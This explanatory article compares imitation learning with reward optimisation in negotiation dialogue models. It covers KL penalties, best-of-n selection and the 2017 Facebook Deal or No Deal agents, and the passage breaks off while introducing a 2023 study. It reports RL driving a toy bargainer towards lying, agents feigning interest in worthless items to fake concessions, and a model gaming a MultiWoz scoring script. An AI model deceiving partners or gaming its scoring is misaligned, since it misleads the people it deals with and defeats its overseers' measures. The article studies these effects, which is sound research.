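# Imitating human negotiators or optimising for reward: what human data does and does not guarantee in dialogue models

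## How a dialogue model learns from human conversations and from reward

A dialogue model is a program that writes the next message in a conversation, given the messages so far. Many such models do tasks whose results can be scored, such as booking a table, describing a picture so that a listener can pick it out, dividing goods or settling a price. Developers commonly train them in two stages. The model first learns to imitate recorded human conversations. It then practises the task, usually with another program as its partner, while training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, called this the standard pipeline for goal-oriented dialogue agents. They also described its usual side effect, language drift, in which a model trained only for the score slowly loses the grammar and word meanings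 it learned from people.

Large chatbots now go through a longer version of this training sequence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists supervised fine-tuning on example answers, tuning towards human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Because optimisation comes after imitation, the question is how much of the human behaviour remains at the end of training, and what preserves it.

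### A small bargain

Two players, one of them a model, must divide one book, two hats and four balls. Each player has private point values for the items. The model gets nothing for the book, 3 points for each hat and 1 for each ball, so the whole pile is worth 10 points to it. The players chat, and then each enters the division it thinks they agreed on. If the entries differ, or if the players never agree, both score zero. This is a variant of the game that Facebook's negotiation agents played in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017).

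Economists call this multi-issue bargaining. Because the players value the items differently, some divisions waste value. For example, if the model keeps a book that is worth nothing to it but that its partner wants, handing the book over would help the partner without hurting the model. A deal is Pareto-optimal when neither side can gain without the other losing. The agreement rate, or deal rate, is the share of negotiations that end in a valid deal. It needs to be reported with the average score, because a stubborn bargainer can score very well in the deals it closes but badly across all its negotiations. In bargaining over a single price, the usual measure is the surplus share. If a seller would accept $60 and a buyer would pay $100, a sale creates a total gain of $40, and at a price of $90 the seller captures $30 of it, or 75%.

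Suppose the partner offers the model one hat and two balls. The model can accept and score 5 points. It can make a counter-offer, asking for both hats and leaving everything else, and score 6. Or it can lie by saying that the book is worth the most to it, then "give up" the book in exchange for both hats and three balls, and score 9. Assume the partner agrees in each case, and that out of a hundred people in this position, 70 accept, 29 make the counter-offer and one lies.

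The figures are invented, but Lewis and colleagues give reasons to expect that ordering. A model trained on human bargaining will often assign a higher probability to accepting than to making a counter-offer, because there are fewer ways to agree than to propose something else. A deceptive message may earn a high reward, but it will tend to have a low probability because the people in their data were generally honest.

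### Learning from the record

Imitation, also known as supervised learning or behaviour cloning, trains the model to predict each word a person wrote (strictly, each token, which is a word or a piece of one). The model receives its item values and the conversation so far, and computes a probability for every possible next word. Training then changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, to make the word the person actually wrote slightly more probable. This reduces the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the recorded words.

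This calculation does not include points. In the example, a perfect imitator accepts 70% of the time and lies 1% of the time, and it copies people's poor bargains as closely as their good ones.

Perplexity measures how closely a model imitates human text, with lower values meaning a closer match. It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each human word. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

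### Learning from the score

Reinforcement learning (RL) keeps the same network and the same way of producing words but changes the training signal. The model holds a whole conversation and receives one number, the reward, at the end, with no indication of which sentence earned it. The simplest method, REINFORCE, subtracts a running average of past rewards from the new one. If the difference is positive, every word the model said in that conversation becomes somewhat more probable in its context; if it is negative, every word becomes somewhat less probable.

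The human mix averages 5.33 points. Accepting earns slightly less than that, so training makes it less common. The counter-offer earns 0.67 more than average and the lie 3.67 more. At first the model lies in only one in a hundred conversations, so in the early updates the average push towards the counter-offer is about five times as strong as the push towards the lie. A researcher who stopped training there would see a model that bargains more firmly but is still almost always honest. With more training, the model lies more often, which strengthens the push towards lying. If nothing else is in the objective, the model eventually lies every time.

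In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) use the term "distribution collapse" for the result of optimising for reward alone. The best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring output, or shares it among outputs that tie. They stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

Real people are slow and expensive partners for the practice conversations, so researchers generally use a model to stand in for the human. When this simulated partner is a copy of the model in training, the method is called self-play. The copy may be frozen or may keep learning alongside the original.

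### Five ways for human data to enter

The most obvious way human data influences RL is through the starting weights. RL begins from the imitator's weights, so its first attempts are human-like, and it has little chance of discovering a reply that the imitator would almost never produce. In *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found that learning from human data first and self-play afterwards beat the reverse order in two cooperative games. But the starting weights don't limit where training ends, because RL can change them from the first update.

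Developers can also continue imitation training during RL by mixing supervised updates with reward updates. Lowe and colleagues compare several schedules, including alternating blocks of each type, choosing between them at random at every step, and freezing the part of the model that generates messages. The supervised updates raise the probability of recorded replies in recorded situations. In situations with little or no data, such as a long run of refusals that no human pair ever had, they affect the model only through generalisation from other situations. They also train the model to reproduce everything in the record, including occasional lies.

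A simulated partner trained on human dialogues influences the model indirectly, by affecting which messages earn reward. If the partner learned English from people, a garbled request for the hats wins no hats. The partner therefore preserves human wording and meaning only to the extent that its replies depend on them. If it responds to a false claim about the book by offering more, it rewards the false claim. A partner that is also learning preserves human usage less well, because the two models can change their usage together and still score well. Lewis and colleagues kept their partner fixed because updating both models led them away from human language.

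Another option is to add a KL penalty, which reduces the model's reward when it drifts from the model trained on human conversations. The penalty for using a reply grows as the reply's probability rises above the probability that the human-trained model gives it.

Last, the human model can supply the candidate messages. Developers freeze it, sample several messages from it, and let a separate component choose among them by expected reward. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, did this with twenty candidate captions for a picture, training only the component that chose. Every message is then something the human model would write, but the selection changes how often each kind of message appears. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula which implies that if the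 highest-reward reply has human probability p, picking the best of n samples produces it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten candidates, the lie goes from 1% to 9.6%. Its probability can rise at most n-fold, which is a real limit when n is 10 but hardly one when n is 500, since the lie then appears 99% of the time.

The 2017 Facebook agents used all of these except the penalty.

### What there is to preserve

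"Staying human-like" covers at least five different things, including fluent wording, word meaning and shared conventions. Fluency is the most visible, but a message can be good English and still use "ball" to mean a hat. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) reports an experiment in which adding a fluency term to the reward reduced drift somewhat, but the messages still stopped matching their intended meaning. Shared conventions are workable habits that a population happens to have in common, such as taking "the rest" to mean every item not yet mentioned, or treating "deal" as final. Lazaridou and colleagues call the loss of fluency structural drift, the loss of literal meaning semantic drift, and the case where people interpret a message differently from how the speaker's training partner does pragmatic drift.

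Their taxonomy comes from a cooperative game, where speaker and listener win or lose together, so it omits strategy (when to concede or hold out) and honesty, which matter most when interests conflict. The lie about the book is fluent and fits the conventions of haggling. It also uses "book" in its ordinary sense, and would fail otherwise. A method that perfectly preserved wording, meaning and conventions would therefore not prevent the lie.

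A *guarantee* should mean a property that, under stated conditions, still holds after optimisation, however long the training runs and whatever behaviour earns reward. A property that usually survives moderate training is a tendency. The bargainer's near-honesty after the early updates was a tendency, and more of the same training removed it.

### What a KL penalty holds in place

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each reply the new model might give, we divide its probability under the new model by its probability under the human model and take the logarithm. The divergence of the new model from the human model is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the new model's probabilities. It is zero when the two models are identical. Dropping replies that humans give can raise the divergence much less than favouring replies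 that humans rarely give. In the example, a model that always accepts, and so drops the other two replies, has a divergence of only 0.36, while one that always lies has a divergence of 4.61. If a model ever sends a message with human probability zero, its divergence is infinite.

KL-penalised training maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ human model)

where β sets the price of departure. In practice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the reward usually arrives once, at the end, while the training code charges the penalty token by token. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early use of the penalty on language models, gives several reasons for it, among them keeping text coherent and keeping the model within the range where a learned reward is reliable. In a bargaining game with exact points the worry about a faulty learned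 reward falls away, though the points still leave out honesty.

The objective has an exact solution, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves in a few lines:

new probability = human probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The idea behind the proof is that training has nothing left to gain once every reply has the same reward after its penalty is subtracted. With β at 1, the lie ends up 27 times as common as among humans. Its penalty is the logarithm of that ratio, 3.29, which reduces its 9 points to 5.71. The counter-offer's penalty of 0.29 reduces its 6 points to 5.71. Accepting has become rarer than among humans, so its penalty is negative and raises its 5 points by 0.71, also to 5.71.

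| Reply | Reward | Human model | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 5 | 70% | 65% | 34% | 2% |
| Counter-offer | 6 | 29% | 33% | 39% | 7% |
| Lie | 9 | 1% | 2% | 27% | 91% |

With a large penalty for departing from the human mix, the model stays close to it, and its average reward rises only from 5.33 to 5.41. At β = 1 the average is 6.46, and much of the gain comes from lying. Perplexity, measured on the human choices among these three replies, rises from 1.9 to 2.8. This shows that the model's choices have changed but not how, and the sentences are as grammatical as before. Lewis and colleagues caution that their own perplexity figures may also reflect different decisions about what to say as much as worse language.

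If no human ever lies here, the human probability of the lie is exactly zero. Multiplying zero by any exponential gives zero, so the lie's probability stays at zero however many points it earns. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves the general version for tasks with a right answer: if the reference model gives successful answers no probability, neither does the penalised optimum, and if the reference model succeeds with certainty, so does the optimum. The penalty therefore guarantees that responses with zero probability stay at zero, but it can let rare ones become common.

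A reply can become more common by a factor of at most exp(gap / β), where the gap is the difference between its reward and the lowest one available. This limit loosens fast as β falls. For the lie, it is about 55 at β = 1 and about 3,000 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.2, even a one-in-a-million lie would be chosen more than 90% of the time. Other rules limit the factor directly. The "quantilizer" of Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ranks actions by expected score and picks at random from the top tenth of the human distribution. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), its expected harm is at most ten times that of simply acting like the human distribution. In the example, it would lie 10% of the time, however large the reward for lying.

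Trained language models hardly ever give a message zero probability, so a guarantee that relies on impossible messages rarely applies. Zhao notes that the models usually give every token in the vocabulary some probability, so a whole message can be extremely unlikely without being ruled out. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes the penalty as a way to keep a model within the support of its reference, meaning the outputs to which the reference gives any probability. For a neural network, that set can include nearly every string of words. The reference is also only an estimate of human behaviour, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that staying close to a learned imitator need not mean staying close to the people it imitates. A developer who needs certain messages to have zero probability has to impose that explicitly. Korbak and colleagues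 describe doing this for a rule such as never producing a curse word, by setting the probability of every offending message to zero and rescaling the rest. That works for curse words because a program can recognise them. To rule out the lie about the book in the same way, the filter would have to compare what the message claims with what the book is worth to the model.

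## Deal or No Deal: the 2017 Facebook experiment

The game with the book, the hats and the balls comes from Facebook's AI research lab, where Lewis and colleagues trained a model to imitate human bargainers, then used two methods to make it score higher. They tested each version against a simulated partner and against people, so their results show how far the model moved from human behaviour and whether its gains carried over to human opponents.

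### The human dialogues

The team hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paired them to bargain by text. The workers produced 5,808 dialogues across 2,236 scenarios. A scenario is one pile of items together with each player's private values for them. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019), which reuses the data and the reward, counts 5,805 dialogues. Other researchers have since replayed the game with a large language model.

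Each pile held five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls. The whole pile was worth 10 points to each player, and every item had some value for at least one of them. Some items had value for both, so the two players could never both score 10. After ten turns they could end the game without a deal.

The human negotiators reached a deal in 80.1% of the dialogues and scored 6.0 on average, apparently with failures counted as zero. Of their deals, 76.9% were Pareto-optimal. In the rest, one person could have scored more without the other scoring less. Pay may partly explain why they didn't do better. Workers earned 15 cents per dialogue plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximal score, so a mediocre deal seems to have paid no more than no deal.

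### How the four systems choose a message

To build the imitation system, the researchers turned each dialogue into two training examples, one from each player's side. In each example, the model received that player's values and learned to predict the words of both players, with markers showing who wrote what. A separate part of the network read the finished conversation and predicted the agreed division. The network had no pre-training, so all its English came from these negotiations.

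The imitation model samples a message word by word. The researchers made the sampling less random by doubling the network's raw score for each word, which squares the probabilities and rescales them. If each of the three replies in the earlier example were a single word, this would raise the probability of acceptance from 70% to 85% and lower that of the counter-offer from 29% to 15%. The system therefore tends to exaggerate whatever people do most often, even before any reward is introduced.

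The RL system started from the imitation weights and bargained with a frozen copy of the imitation model in 4,086 simulated conversations. It received a REINFORCE update after each one. These updates gave later words more credit, so a word twenty steps before the end counted a little over a third as much as the last one. After every four REINFORCE updates, the researchers made one supervised update on sixteen human examples, for a total of roughly a thousand supervised updates.

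Facebook's announcement described this as a division of labour, in which supervised learning connects language with meaning and RL helps decide which message to send. But the training did not enforce that division, because each RL update changed the same weights that produce the wording.

The rollout system uses the same weights as the imitation model and changes only how it picks its message. At each turn it samples ten candidate messages. For each candidate, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, writing both sides, and calculates the points it would get. It reduces those points when the simulated conversation leaves the final division uncertain, because negotiators score zero if they enter different divisions. It sends the candidate with the highest average score.

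The paper illustrates this with a partner who offers one book and asks for everything else. If the model replies "Great deal, thanks!", it gets the book and 1 point in the simulated conversations. If it replies that it needs all three hats, the simulated partner gives in on one run, which earns the model 9 points, and offers two hats on another, which earns it 6. The second reply averages 7.5 points, so the model sends it. The fourth system, RL with rollouts, runs the same search using the RL-trained weights.

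### More deals in simulation, fewer with people

The table gives each system's average score out of 10, with its partner's score in brackets. Failed negotiations count as zero except in the last column.

| System | Score against imitation model | Deals with imitation model | Score against people | Deals with people | Score in completed deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 (5.5) | 87.9% | 4.7 (5.8) | 76.5% | 6.2 |
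| RL | 7.1 (4.2) | 89.9% | 4.3 (5.0) | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Rollouts | 7.3 (5.1) | 92.9% | 5.2 (5.4) | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| RL with rollouts | 8.3 (4.2) | 94.4% | 4.6 (4.2) | 57.2% | 8.0 |

All these figures are the same in the preprint and in the copy that Lewis and colleagues posted themselves in June 2017. The slides for Lewis's talk at Stanford that August, *Deal of No Deal?*, repeat the models' scores. The paper came out in September in the proceedings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing, with "for" changed to "of" in its subtitle, *End-to-End Learning of Negotiation Dialogues*.

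Imitation alone did not reproduce human bargaining. When two imitation models bargained with each other, only 49.6% of their deals were Pareto-optimal, compared with 76.9% for pairs of people. Against people, the imitation model scored 4.7 and its partners scored 5.8. Lewis and colleagues describe the model as fluent but too willing to compromise. In his talk, Lewis illustrated this with an exchange in which the partner says they will take everything and the model replies that this sounds good.

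Such a partner is easy to exploit, and the optimised systems were trained or planned against it. All three scored higher and closed more deals than the imitation model in simulation, but they closed fewer deals than it did with people. RL with rollouts reached agreement in 94.4% of its simulated negotiations but in only 57.2% of those with people.

Much of the difference came from how people and the imitation model responded to pressure. The optimised models tended to repeat the same demand in different words, which worked better on the imitation model than on people. Human partners often preferred zero points to giving in. In one conversation from Lewis's slides, the model says four times that it will take the balls and the hat, while its human partner asks whether it is reading the messages and then calls off the deal. Conversations with people averaged 7.2 turns for RL with rollouts and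 5.3 for the imitation model.

When RL with rollouts negotiated with people, 82.4% of the deals it completed were Pareto-optimal, a higher share than human pairs achieved. That figure excludes the 43% of negotiations that ended without a deal, in which neither side scored any points.

In Pacific Standard's *Art(ificial Mastery) of the Deal*, Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, compared the training to practising a board game. He said that practising against a model of an adversary is useful only if the model resembles the adversary you will face. The frozen imitator resembled people well enough to keep the RL model's language understandable to them, but it was much less like them in how long it would put up with a stubborn opponent.

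### Did reinforcement learning beat imitation?

Lewis and colleagues say in their introduction that they show for the first time that dialogue agents trained end to end with RL outperform their supervised counterparts in negotiations with humans. Their results for points earned contradict this. In negotiations with people, the agent trained with RL alone averaged 4.3 points, while the imitation agent averaged 4.7. Adding RL to the agent that used rollouts also lowered its average, from 5.2 to 4.6.

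The average score across all dialogues is the deal rate multiplied by the average score in completed deals. RL raised the score in completed deals from 6.2 to 6.4, but the deal rate fell from 76.5% to 67.3%. At 6.4 points per deal, the RL system would have needed a deal rate of about 74% to match the imitation model's average score.

The claim holds if we look only at completed deals, but that ignores the points a system loses by driving partners away. It also holds if we compare each system with its human partner, as Lewis did in his talk. Imitation finished 1.1 points behind its partners, RL 0.7 behind and rollouts 0.2 behind, while RL with rollouts finished 0.4 ahead. But RL narrowed the gap because its partners scored 0.8 points less than imitation's did, while RL itself scored 0.4 less than imitation. Total points are the fairest test because RL was rewarded in training for its own points,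 not its lead over its partner, and the rules of the game score a failed negotiation as zero.

The paper gives neither error bars nor the number of conversations with people, so a difference of 0.4 may be partly due to chance, and scores of 4.6 and 4.7 are effectively tied. Lewis also listed sensitivity to training settings among RL's drawbacks, so a different run might have scored better. Rollouts alone scored 5.2 against 4.7 for imitation, which gives some support to the broader idea that optimising for reward can improve on imitating people. The evidence for RL in particular is much weaker than the introduction suggests.

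Facebook also claimed that its best agent, which used both RL and rollouts, matched human negotiators. It based this on the agent getting the better deal about as often as the worse one. The agent outscored its human partners, by 4.6 to 4.2. But the agent and its partner averaged only 8.8 points between them, whereas two people bargaining with each other averaged 12, or 6.0 each.

### Human weights, less human choices

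Lewis and colleagues also measured how closely each system's language matched what people wrote. Perplexity on held-out human messages was 5.47 for the imitation model and 5.86 for the RL model. This difference compounds with each word, so at the average message length of 7.6 words, the RL model typically gives the person's exact wording about 40% less probability than the imitation model does.

They then had each system rank the 2,083 distinct human messages in the test data and checked where it placed the message the person had actually sent. A lower number means a closer match, and a random ordering would average about 1,042. Imitation averaged 521.8 and RL 517.6, so RL was very slightly more human-like by this measure. Rollouts averaged 844.1 and RL with rollouts 859.8, both closer to random ordering than to imitation.

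RL can affect perplexity and rank differently. If it moves probability towards messages that are not on the list, all the listed messages become less probable, which raises perplexity, but their order can stay the same.

Rollouts change what the model sends even though they leave the imitation weights unchanged. The weights determine which candidates come up, but the simulated score determines which one the model sends. In the earlier example, picking the best of ten candidates raises the share of lies to 9.6%. It also cuts acceptance, the most common human reply, from 70% to 2.8%, because the model accepts only when all ten candidates are acceptances. It makes the counter-offer in the remaining 87.6% of cases.

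Perplexity calculated from the weights would still be 5.47 after this shift, because the weights are the same. Ranking whole messages can show the shift, because the ranking can include the scores that decide which message the model sends.

The human-trained weights preserved the wording of individual sentences fairly well. Lewis and colleagues found that 76% of the imitation model's messages in self-play already appeared in the training data. They read the remaining messages and judged the overwhelming majority to be fluent English in isolation.

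### Saying "Deal" before the deal is done

Sentences that are fluent in isolation can still make a confusing message. The RL with rollouts model often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. One conversation in the paper shows a similar pattern. The model asks for the only hat and the only book, but the human refuses and asks for the book. The model answers "Ok. I will take the book and one hat", repeating its first demand. The human eventually settles for the balls, and the model scores 10.

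Lewis and colleagues suggest that the habit comes from the human dialogues, where messages beginning with "I agree" tend to come at the end of a negotiation and are rarely followed by more bargaining. A model that has learned this pattern will predict that a message beginning with "Deal" is likely to end in acceptance, even if the rest contains new terms. The frozen partner learned from the same dialogues, so it probably rewarded the habit during RL too.

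People stop bargaining after "Deal" because they have already agreed on the terms. Putting the word before an unsettled offer does not settle it. Imitation teaches the model that the word and the end of bargaining go together, but not why, and optimisation then favours using the word to end the bargaining. A human partner still understands the word and the grammar, but can see at once from the rest of the message that the model has broken the convention that "deal" closes the negotiation.

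### Feigned interest in worthless items

Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" in which their models showed interest in an item that was worth nothing to them and later "compromised" by giving it up. In their printed example, the RL with rollouts model bargains with a human over four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat is worth 5 points to the model, and the books and ball are worth nothing. Each book is worth 1 point to the human, and the hats and ball are worth 2 points each.

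The model opens by offering the ball in return for everything else. The human refuses, saying the ball is worth nothing to them. The model then says it needs the hats and the human can have the rest, and the human accepts. The model scores 10 and the human 6. The hats are the only items worth points to the model, but because it first asked for the books as well, settling for the hats looks like a concession.

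Rollouts can produce this tactic without explicitly representing what the human believes. The opening demand carries little risk in simulation. If the partner accepts, the model gets both hats and scores 10. If the partner objects, the model can give up the books without losing a point, and partners who have learned from people will often accept an offer that looks like a compromise. Averaging the simulated scores can be enough to favour that opening. Lewis and colleagues note that deceit requires hypotheses about another agent's beliefs, and say their agents "have *learnt to deceive*". Their example supports the narrower claim that optimising for points can select messages likely to give a person a false impression.

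Even that reading takes some interpretation, because the model never states that the books are valuable to it, and opening with a demand for too much is ordinary haggling. The human makes the clearest misstatement in the conversation, since the ball was worth 2 points to them. The example also doesn't show that the feint was necessary, because the human might have accepted the final offer if the model had made it at the start.

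Accounts of where the tactic came from also differ. Batra told Pacific Standard that no human had programmed it and that it emerged as the bots tried things out in practice games. Facebook called it a tactic "that people use regularly", whereas Lewis and colleagues describe the people in their data as generally honest. These accounts could all be true if feints were present but fairly uncommon in the human dialogues. The model would then occasionally produce one as a candidate, and selecting for score would make it send feints more often than people do. But without a count of feints in the human dialogues and in each system's conversations, we cannot tell how much of the behaviour came from the data and how much from the reward.

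### The frozen partner and the "invented language"

In some early experiments, the researchers let both models learn during RL, and the models' English became incoherent. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) reproduced an exchange in which one agent repeats that "balls have zero to me to me to me" and the other replies "i i can i i i everything else". The reward in those runs depended only on the points from the deal, so changing their usage together did not reduce the models' reward. The fact-checking site Snopes quotes an example from Batra in which saying "the" five times comes to mean wanting five copies of an item.

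It is unclear how much the garbled messages communicated. Lewis told Snopes that the agents had a simple language "in some sense", while The Register thought they were hardly speaking a language at all. The paper mentions the agents' divergence from human language only in passing and does not measure it.

Lewis and colleagues froze one partner to stop this joint drift and added the supervised updates as a second safeguard. They published no comparison of the two, so their results do not show which did more to preserve the English.

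At the end of July 2017, the press turned the early runs into a story about machines escaping control. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, recalls the Telegraph's headline, "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". Many reports suggested that Facebook had acted out of fear. Lewis told Snopes that nobody had panicked and the project had not been shut down. The team had stopped some experiments in which the models were not using English words as people do, then used additional techniques to correct this, because it wanted to build bots that could communicate with people.

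The Register rejected the alarmist version too, but it attributed the garbled text to a software bug. That is also misleading, because the models were improving at what the researchers had chosen to reward, which did not include good English.

The dates do not fit the shutdown story either. Facebook announced the research on 14 June, more than six weeks before the wave of headlines, and the researchers had already explained in the paper why they froze one partner. The RL agents they tested with people had trained with both safeguards. Few of those people appeared to realise they were talking to a machine, but the researchers had told them that their partners were human.

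## Optimising strategy apart from wording, and changing the reward

Facebook's 2017 agents chose their demands and their words in a single network, so every reward update could change both. In 2018 and 2019, two research groups used RL only for the larger choices, such as whether to make a counter-offer, and did not apply it to the part that writes sentences. In 2023, another group returned to the 2017 design and varied the reward and the simulated partner. All three groups started from human negotiation dialogues and used small networks that are now mostly of historical interest, but their comparisons still help separate effects that are mixed together in the Facebook results.

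### A bargainer in three parts

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, built a bargainer from a parser, a manager and a generator. The parser uses hand-written rules to reduce each incoming message to a coarse dialogue act, a short code for its bargaining move. For example, "I am willing to pay $15" becomes propose(price=15). The first price in a conversation counts as a proposal, a new price after that as a counter-offer, and a message that starts with a question word as an enquiry.

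The manager is a neural network that reads the codes so far and predicts the next one. It learns to imitate human dialogues that the parser has converted into codes. The generator then finds a sentence that a person used to make the same move in a similar context, and inserts the manager's price. It stores "How about $150?" as "How about [price]?", so the same sentence works for any price.

RL updates only the manager, so however long it runs, every sentence still comes from a person, with only details such as the price changed. This guarantees that each sentence is fluent, but not that it is true. The code for answering a question, "inform", doesn't specify the answer, and the generator picks a reply by how well the surrounding words match, without checking it against the item for sale.

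The team tested the design on Deal or No Deal and on a new dataset, CraigslistBargain. To build CraigslistBargain, they copied 1,402 advertisements from the classified-ads site Craigslist and paid Mechanical Turk workers to haggle over them as buyers and sellers, which produced 6,682 dialogues. Both players see the listing price, but only the buyer sees a target price of 50%, 70% or 90% of the listing price. In one dialogue about a television listed at $275, the buyer has a target of $192 and opens at $150. The seller asks for $245 and offers free delivery, and they settle on $225 with delivery included.

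He and colleagues encouraged the workers to embellish. The worker selling the television knows only what the advertisement says, but promises the buyer that the set has no scratches. In another dialogue, a buyer pleads for a low price on behalf of a sick mother. A model that imitates these dialogues well will learn to make such claims, so this human baseline is less honest by design than the one Lewis and colleagues described.

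### Readable messages, few deals

He et al. trained one imitation model to predict words, as in 2017, and another to predict dialogue acts. For Craigslist, they then trained each with RL for 5,000 simulated dialogues against a frozen imitation model. The self-interested reward, or utility, is 1 at the bargainer's ideal price, 0 halfway between the listing price and the buyer's target, and −1 if the negotiation fails. Mechanical Turk workers then chatted with each system and rated from 1 to 5 whether it had shown reasonable human behaviour.

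| System on Craigslist | Human-likeness | Utility | Deals | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | −0.07 | 91% | −0.15 |
| Imitation, words | 3.0 | −0.32 | 75% | −0.49 |
| Imitation, acts | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% | −0.11 |
| Imitation, acts, with hand-written rules | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% | −0.08 |
| RL, words | 1.7 | 1.00 | 31% | −0.38 |
| RL, acts | 2.8 | 1.00 | 22% | −0.56 |

The utility of 1.00 must cover only completed deals, because both RL systems failed to reach a deal in most negotiations. The last column combines utility with the deal rate and counts each failure as −1, as the training reward did.

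RL over words removed most of the variety in the model's language. Three sentences made up 81.6% of its messages, and it almost always opened with "i can pick it up" before naming its target price. Its human-likeness rating was 1.3 points below that of word-level imitation, while RL over acts lowered the rating by only 0.5 points. On Deal or No Deal, the drops were 2.1 and 0.4 points, respectively.

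This comparison is somewhat unfair to the word-based system. The dialogue-act system could draw on a stock of human sentences, and on Deal or No Deal the researchers trained the word-based system without the supervised updates that Lewis and colleagues had mixed into RL. The results show that human sentences are protected when RL cannot change them, but not how much the dialogue acts contributed on their own.

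Strategy was not protected in the same way. With the self-interested reward, both RL systems learned to insist on their ideal price. The act-based RL system got that price whenever it closed a deal, but it closed only 22% of its negotiations, compared with 84% for act-based imitation. Its average reward with people was −0.56, against −0.11 for imitation, so it did much worse on the measure it was trained to optimise. On Deal or No Deal, act-based RL scored 3.3 points and act-based imitation scored 5.2.

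He et al. blame the frozen partner model, which gave in to insistence more readily than people do, as the one used in 2017 had. Applying RL to dialogue acts instead of words did not fix this.

The team also tried rewarding fairness, meaning a small gap between the two players' utilities, and the length of the conversation. As a buyer, the model trained for length asked questions in 42.4% of its messages, compared with 30.2% for other models, and it tended to hold back its formal offer even after the two sides had agreed. But in Craigslist negotiations with people, neither reward did better than act-based imitation on the measure it was meant to improve. The gap in utility was 0.56 with the fairness reward and 0.12 with imitation, and conversations averaged 11.8 messages with the length reward and 14.0 with imitation. On Deal or No Deal, the length reward did raise the average, from 7.0 messages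 to 11.0. He and colleagues conclude that act-level RL optimises different goals while staying human-like, but their figures support the claim about staying human-like better than the claim about optimising.

A program with a hand-written pricing rule did better than the programs trained on any of the rewards. Its manager picked the type of move from patterns in the human data, but every counter-offer split the difference between the two sides' current prices. This program received the highest human-likeness rating of any program and the best average reward in the table.

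### Letting the network invent its own moves

A parser with hand-written rules is practical for haggling over one price but much harder to build for open-ended conversation. In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, Tiancheng Zhao, Kaige Xie and Maxine Eskenazi trained a network to learn its own moves from the Deal or No Deal dialogues. In the version that did best on this game, the network's encoder reads the conversation before each message and picks values for ten hidden variables, each with twenty possible values. The decoder then turns those values into words. Both parts learn by predicting human messages, without labels for what any value means.

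If we call one setting of all ten variables a code, the probability of a message is

P(message | conversation) = sum over all codes of P(code | conversation) × P(message | code)

RL updates only the encoder, so it changes the first factor but not the second. It also treats each message as one decision instead of a series of word choices, which makes it easier to work out which decision led to the reward.

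The table gives the results on Deal or No Deal. The points and deals come from conversations with a simulated partner, and the last column counts the different messages each model used across the test scenarios.

| Model | Perplexity | Points | Deals | Different messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level imitation | 5.23 | 3.75 | 59% | 109 |
| Word-level RL | 8.23 | 7.61 | 86% | 5 |
| Hidden-variable imitation | 5.35 | 2.65 | 41% | 58 |
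| Hidden-variable RL | 6.14 | 7.27 | 87% | 202 |

Word-level RL earned slightly more points but ended up using only five different messages, even though it still received one supervised update for every four RL updates. In one printed conversation it says "I need the hat and ball" three times, until the partner gives up a hat worth 6 of its 10 points. The hidden-variable model had no supervised updates during RL, yet its range of messages grew. It asked about preferences, requested different divisions and suggested that the partner take the rest.

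Perplexity rose in both cases. At 7.6 words per message, a typical human message becomes about thirty times less probable after word-level RL and about three times less probable after hidden-variable RL. The decoder is the same before and after hidden-variable RL, so the smaller rise must come from the encoder choosing different codes.

Freezing the decoder protects wording less reliably than retrieving human sentences does. Ten variables with twenty values each allow about ten trillion codes, and training on 5,805 dialogues can cover only a tiny fraction of them. RL could therefore settle on a code that the decoder was never trained to turn into words. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi suspect that a similar problem made RL unstable in a version with continuous variables.

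The contrast was sharper on MultiWoz, a collection of dialogues in which people ask an information service about things such as trains. The model writes replies inside recorded conversations that don't change in response, so no partner has to understand it. Word-level RL raised the success rate from 61% to 79% by stringing together train numbers and days, which satisfied the scoring script, but perplexity rose from 3.98 to 17.11. Hidden-variable RL also reached 79%, and its perplexity rose only from 4.05 to 5.22.

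These models were trained and scored against the same simulated partner, and no people negotiated with them. The 2017 RL agent had done much worse with people than in simulation. A model that produces 202 different messages may be more pleasant to read than one that produces five, but it can still fail to compromise.

### Same starting point, different reward and partner

In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) did test their agents on people. They trained six agents from the same imitation model, one for each combination of two rewards and three practice partners, using RL over words as in the 2017 work.

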